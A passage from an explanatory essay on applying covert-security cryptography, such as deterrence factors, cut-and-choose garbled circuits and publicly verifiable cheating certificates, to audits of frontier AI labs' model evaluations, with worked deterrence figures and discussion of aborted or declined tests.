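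Later events partly support the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published two days after the Reuters report, announced that the nonprofit METR was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that these agreements provide less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an earlier review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions.

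All of this concerns what a lab enters or what the public gets to read. Nobody has shown that a frontier lab falsified the computation in an audit. But few audits so far would have revealed it, so an auditor can't infer from the record how a lab would behave if a false number could save an important release.

### Catching a cheat with a fixed probability

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed a cryptographic security model for companies that would cheat if they expected to get away with it. A protocol in this model need not prevent cheating, but it must catch it with at least a fixed probability ε, called the deterrence factor.

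The definition changes the ideal world. The attacker can now send the trusted party the instruction "cheat", and the trusted party draws lots:

- With probability ε, it tells the honest party that the other side cheated.
- With probability 1 − ε, it says nothing, shows the attacker the honest party's input and lets the attacker choose the honest party's output.

A protocol π has covert security with deterrence factor ε if

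for every A there is an S such that ideal_ε(f, S) ≈ real(π, A)

where ideal_ε is this modified ideal world and the rest is as in the malicious definition. In the strongest version of the definition, a cheat who is caught learns nothing. In a weaker version, the cheat sees the honest party's input either way. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in the longer journal article, compare this to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. An auditor with secret questions should insist on the strongest version, because otherwise a lab could accept being caught as the price of reading them.

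The guaranteed chance of detection depends on how often the lab cheats. A lab that cheats in 1% of runs can't be caught in more than 1% of them, so the definition requires only that a lab cheating with probability p be caught with probability at least εp.

"Cheating" here means achieving something that the ordinary ideal world doesn't allow, such as sending 21 instead of 16 to raise a score. It doesn't include entering the cautious version of a model as input, so the auditor still needs a commitment to the weights, whatever the value of ε.

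Aumann and Lindell built such a protocol with cut-and-choose. The lab makes ℓ garbled circuits, and the auditor opens all but one. The auditor also splits each bit of its input into m random pieces, so that the lab can't learn the bit by corrupting one oblivious transfer. The deterrence factor is

ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

With ℓ = m = 3, ε is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. With ℓ = m = 10, it is about 0.9.

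Secret sharing can take less work to protect against cheating. *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost* (Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen, 2009) shows how to turn a semi-honest protocol into one that catches cheating with probability 1/4, for about twice the work. The method requires an honest majority, so a third organisation has to take part.

### How large ε has to be

Let G be what the lab gains from an undetected cheat, and P what it loses if it is punished. Detection doesn't always lead to punishment, so let q be the chance that it does. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected penalty exceeds the expected gain:

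ε × q × P > (1 − ε) × G

Suppose a false pass lets a lab release a model three months earlier, which is worth $400 million to it, and that punishment would cost it $1 billion in fines and lost business. If cheating is detected with probability ε = 1/2 and always punished when detected, the expected penalty is $500 million and the expected gain is $200 million, so a lab that only counts money won't cheat. If the lab can explain away four out of five accusations, the expected penalty falls to $100 million, which is less than the expected gain, so the same lab would cheat.

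Solving the inequality for ε gives ε > G/(G + qP). The table shows how many garbled circuits this takes, assuming that m is large enough to make its effect on ε negligible:

| Gain from a false pass | Chance that detection leads to punishment | ε must exceed | Circuits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | 100% | 28.6% | 2 |
| $400 million | 20% | 66.7% | 4 |
| $4 billion | 100% | 80% | 6 |
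| $4 billion | 20% | 95.2% | 22 |

The work grows roughly in proportion to the number of circuits, so covert security saves the most work when the gain from cheating is modest and punishment is likely. With 22 circuits, the auditor already does about half the work needed for the 40 or so that would make undetected cheating almost impossible.

These figures are invented, and an auditor would have trouble estimating the real ones. A lab close to bankruptcy may care little about P, and a manager whose bonus depends on the release may not be the one who bears it.

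The lab can also choose which step to falsify. If each question is a separate run with ε = 1/2, changing 80 answers without being caught is practically impossible, but adding 80 to the final count takes only one cheat. Counting 1,000 results takes little computation, so it is practical for the auditor to use malicious security for that step, provided the lab can't alter its pieces of the results before they are counted.

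### Evidence that convinces a regulator

In the basic covert model, the auditor learns that the lab cheated but can't prove it to anyone else. The lab can deny it, blame a software fault or accuse the auditor of lying, so q may be low. *Calling out Cheaters* (Asharov and Orlandi, 2012) added public verifiability. When the auditor catches a cheat, it also gets a certificate that any outsider can check.

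With garbled circuits, a protocol of this kind can work as follows:

1. The lab builds each circuit from a short random number, the seed, which completely determines it.
2. The auditor chooses which circuits to check by oblivious transfer, so the lab doesn't know which seeds the auditor receives.
3. The lab signs the circuits and the messages of the transfer.
4. The auditor rebuilds the checked circuits from their seeds. If one is different from the circuit the lab sent, the auditor publishes the signed messages, and anyone can repeat the comparison.

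The lab has to sign before it knows which circuits the auditor will check. Otherwise, it could quit the protocol as soon as the auditor picked a corrupt circuit, leaving the auditor without evidence. The certificate doesn't expose the weights, because the checked circuits contain only the public calculation and random labels. The auditor can't forge the lab's signature, so it can't fabricate a certificate against an honest lab. After the discoveries of December 2026, the two sides should choose one of the newer post-quantum signature schemes, so that a guilty lab can't plausibly claim that someone forged its signature.

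*Calling out Cheaters* argues that public humiliation and legal consequences deter cheating so strongly that even a small ε is enough. In the example with a gain of $4 billion, raising q from 20% to 100% reduces the number of circuits from 22 to 6. A small ε might still not be enough for a gain that large.

A certificate helps only if the auditor may publish it, so the dispute that Reuters reported matters even for a cryptographic audit. In September 2026, a coalition of evaluators demanded freedom to publish, protection from retaliation and access to the companies' boards, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). An audit contract should at least let the auditor send a certificate of cheating to the regulator without the lab's approval.

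### When the lab stops the test

A lab can also avoid a bad result by stopping the test before it finishes, which covert security doesn't count as cheating. The auditor can extend the rule for missing proofs to every kind of protocol and count any unfinished test as failed, so that the lab gains nothing by stopping, even if it already knows the score.

A secure computation that runs for 17 hours and exchanges 199,000 GB can also fail without anyone cheating, so the auditor needs to allow restarts. Each restart should use the same committed weights and the same questions, so that it gives the same result. If the questions changed each time and the lab could see the result before sending it, the lab could abort whenever its model failed and try again. A bad model with a 10% chance of passing on any fresh set of questions would then have a 41% chance of passing within five attempts.

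The two sides also need evidence of who stopped the test, because a dishonest auditor could otherwise use the rule to fail a lab it disliked. In the journal version of the definition of covert security, the trusted party names whoever aborted. In a real audit, they can send signed messages through a neutral relay that records when each one arrives. If a deadline passes, the side whose message was due is responsible for stopping the test.

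The rule is useless if the lab can decline the test. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Declining a voluntary test is not fraud, and a company may have reasons unrelated to the likely result. But if failing has consequences and declining has none, a lab that expects to fail will decline. Regulators therefore have to make the test compulsory or publish the names of labs that refuse it.

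### When one undetected cheat is too many

Covert security suits an audit that the lab has to repeat and whose errors people can correct. If a lab falsifies one score in every annual audit and ε is 1/2, its chance of going undetected for five years is about 3%. In the meantime, customers may use a somewhat worse model than they were promised, but that harm is usually reversible.

Deterrence is less suited to protecting secrets. With ε = 1/2, a lab that tries to read the test questions has an even chance of succeeding, and no later penalty can make it forget them. If the test contains instructions for a cyberattack or a weapon, the auditor shouldn't take that chance.

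The lab has the same worry about the auditor stealing its weights. A small auditing firm with $20 million in assets can't pay a $1 billion penalty, so raising the penalty beyond what the firm owns adds little deterrence. If the stolen model would be worth $1 billion to the firm, the detection probability ε would have to be above 98% to deter it, even if detection always led to punishment. A lab should therefore insist on malicious security against the auditor.

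The deterrence model also fits badly when a pass permits the release of an AI model that could cause a catastrophe, because the deterrence condition compares the lab's gain with its penalty and leaves out the harm to everyone else. A calculating lab may be deterred at ε = 1/2, but a lab that misjudges the odds or is desperate and cheats anyway has an even chance of getting a dangerous model approved. For that decision, the auditor would do better to reveal fresh questions and demand a zero-knowledge proof, which leaves the lab almost no chance of passing off a false result as the committed model's.
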